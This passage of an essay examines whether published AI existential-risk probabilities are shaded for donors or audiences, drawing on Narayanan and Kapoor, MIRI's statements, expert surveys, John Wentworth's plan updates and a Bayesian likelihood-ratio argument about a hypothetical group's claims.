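Audiences can also give speakers a reason to exaggerate. Someone who works at 80,000 Hours, a charity that helps people find high-impact work, described reaching an estimate of about 5% by taking the arguments of more worried experts seriously and then lowering the result, partly out of concern about social pressure among those experts. The same person recognized that if listeners always discount what they hear, a speaker who wants them to end up at the right number has to start with a more extreme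 one.

Another participant asked why so many people settle on 5% rather than 0.1%, and suspected that the figure meant "can't rule it out". Using a round number this way can make stated odds cluster even when nobody has a fundraising motive. If so, a donor who used 5% in a calculation would be treating a habit of speech as a measurement.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and argues that such estimates are little more than guesses. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but nothing sufficiently like an AI takeover has happened. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts, but we have no comparable theory of AI.

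A good record on other questions doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never states a probability below 1%. That forecaster may overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, yet the two forecasters' scores will look almost the same. Even if both answered the same questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take more than 100,000 questions to identify the better forecaster reliably.

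This argument is most convincing about very small risks. It doesn't establish whether 25% is too high, and a government or donor still has to decide what to do without a reliable number. Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to using these estimates in public policy, where officials have to justify costly decisions to people who disagree. They accept that private decision-makers may find forecasts helpful, and a donor's position is closer to theirs than to a government's.

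Their argument also complicates the idea of shading, which assumes that speakers privately hold a definite probability and state a different one. Many people may not have a definite probability in mind. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* reports that respondents' median confidence in their answers about which kinds of catastrophe were most likely was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Someone who thinks the risk is somewhere between 10% and 60% can say 30% in an appeal and 60% to a friend without feeling that either is a lie, even though the audience influenced the number.

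Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that stated odds are biased upward, partly because a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. Bensinger suspected that public estimates were too low. Each could be right about a different audience, and a person who wanted to satisfy both colleagues and outsiders might choose a number in between.

### MIRI as a hard case

If groups shade their odds to raise money, they should state different odds when they don't need any. MIRI offers a rough test. In November 2021, it told supporters that it wouldn't run a formal fundraiser (MIRI, 2021). It later explained that it hadn't needed to raise more money for some time because of large gifts in 2020 and 2021 and a reduced research programme (MIRI, 2024).

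Yudkowsky's proposal to "die with dignity" appeared in April 2022, in the middle of that comfortable period. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to it, describes him as believing that humanity was very likely doomed and that nobody had a strategy that could plausibly work. A colleague later confirmed, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that the most widely supported view among MIRI's research leaders was that humanity's chance of success was very low.

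MIRI was bleakest when it least needed donors, as shading would predict. But when it returned to donors in 2025, it hardly softened its claim of urgency, which counts against the hypothesis. MIRI (2025) wrote that the race to superintelligent AI had put humanity "on course for disaster".

MIRI's claim about tractability changed. In 2022 it was that no plausible strategy existed, and in 2025 it was that people could still prevent the disaster by halting the race. By then MIRI was funding a different remedy, and one of its employees had written that survival seemed more likely if the wider community became much more candid about the danger. A sceptic could call the change shading, but a group that sincerely came to believe what the employee wrote would have changed its appeal in the same way.

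MIRI's anonymous answers also roughly match its public pessimism. Its five respondents in 2021 put the risk at 80% on average, a little less bleak than what Yudkowsky wrote the following year. If MIRI staff had been hiding their despair from the public, their anonymous answers should have been bleaker than the public statements. However, the respondents may not have included Yudkowsky, and five people can't represent an organisation very precisely.

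This case counts against the claim that a group must state middling odds of survival to raise money, but it is much weaker evidence about other groups. MIRI is well known for its pessimism and its supporters expect it, so softening the message might have cost it donations. A new laboratory without that reputation, writing to undecided people, would face different pressures.

### Published odds for research programmes

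Nearly all of these figures concern the danger, but a donor to Greyfield also needs to know about the remedy. A few survey answers come close to addressing it. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that the median risk estimate in the 2020 survey was about 10%, but about 25% if nobody made a directed effort to prevent a catastrophe. Taken at face value, this means the effort removes about 15 percentage points of risk, or 60% of the total.

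That is a very strong claim of tractability for a field that had so few people at the time, and the respondents were estimating the value of their own profession. The figure is also a difference between two medians, so it may not match any one respondent's view of what the effort achieves.

Bensinger's other question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse because humanity hadn't done enough technical safety research. His example of "enough" was ten thousand top researchers working together for the equivalent of 200 years. The median answer was 20%, compared with 30% for misaligned AI in general. Respondents apparently thought that an effort on this scale would remove much of the danger, but a donor can learn little from their answers about what twelve people could do in three years.

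The organisers of the 2026 summit asked respondents which fields most needed significantly more resources, and let them choose up to three. Only 15% picked technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of 14. Advocacy and policy were among the most popular choices. The question was about where additional resources should go, so respondents who didn't pick technical research may still think existing research is valuable.

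Few people publish odds for a single research programme and then return to them, but the alignment theorist John Wentworth has done so for several years. In *The Plan*, from 2021, he proposed to develop a basic theory of how agents and abstract concepts work, and then use it to build an AI that learns human values. He gave this a "better than a 50/50 chance of working in time", although he expected to have only about 10 to 15 years. He also predicted that the field would agree on its main questions and tools within about five years.

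A year later, *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022) revealed that his published odds had been less optimistic than his gut feeling. He had privately expected the work to take about eight years, but he lowered the odds because plans usually run late. He made this adjustment to be more accurate rather than to please readers. He was now slightly more hopeful. Theory was progressing faster than he had expected, but he had missed a target for turning it into working algorithms, and he noted that this combination could be a warning sign.

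The warning turned out to be justified. In *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024), Wentworth wrote that he had largely given up hope that the field would settle on shared questions and tools, and that his probability of a good outcome was "definitely below 50% now". He and a colleague had spent three or four months trying to build an image editor based on the theory. The editor didn't work well and taught them very little, and they considered the project a major mistake. They estimated that they needed to become three or four times as productive to be on track, which he thought difficult but plausible.

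Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, gave no odds. He described the remaining problems and said the pair were looking for their next "foothold". One reader complained that they weren't making much progress given how close Wentworth had said they were.

These revisions look much more like sincere belief than shading. The odds fell when a specific prediction failed, and Wentworth published the bad news himself. But he was writing research updates, not fundraising appeals, so they can't show what he would have told a donor. The figures also measure different things. The first was the chance that his plan would work in time, while the later one was the chance of a good outcome, which might come about without him. A difference between them therefore may not mean that he changed his mind.

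His story illustrates why a test of the hypothesis should focus more on odds of programme success, since events can prove them wrong within a few years. But one researcher's updates are far too few to show whether groups in general pull such odds toward 50%.

### When a number carries no evidence

Greyfield says that its test has an even chance of working. How much a donor should learn from this depends on what Greyfield would have said if the project were less promising. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

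odds after the statement = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that a promising project would make the statement, divided by the chance that an unpromising one would. Suppose a donor initially thinks Greyfield's project is as likely to be promising as not. If 80% of promising projects and 20% of unpromising ones would claim an even chance, the ratio is 4, and the donor should become 80% confident that the project is promising.

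Now suppose that every group has learned to write "an even chance" because it sounds ambitious but believable. Both kinds of project make the claim equally often, so the ratio is 1 and the donor should remain at 50%. Greyfield might have an even chance and sincerely believe it, but the donor can't tell from the claim.

Extreme numbers can be just as uninformative. If a campaign group would put the danger at 95% whatever its staff believed, its statement also has a likelihood ratio of 1.

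Shading doesn't always destroy information, either. If every group halved the log odds of its private estimate before publishing it, 95% would become 81% and 5% would become 19%. A donor who knew the rule could double the published log odds and recover the original figures. The information is lost only when groups with different beliefs state the same number, or when the donor doesn't know how much each group has adjusted.

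A donor can therefore learn more from statements that a weak project would avoid making. Greyfield promised to catch nine out of ten planted goals by December 2029. A group that expected to fail would risk more by making that promise than by making a general claim of an even chance. Wentworth's admission that his odds had fallen is also informative, because someone who always wrote "better than 50/50" would never have published it.
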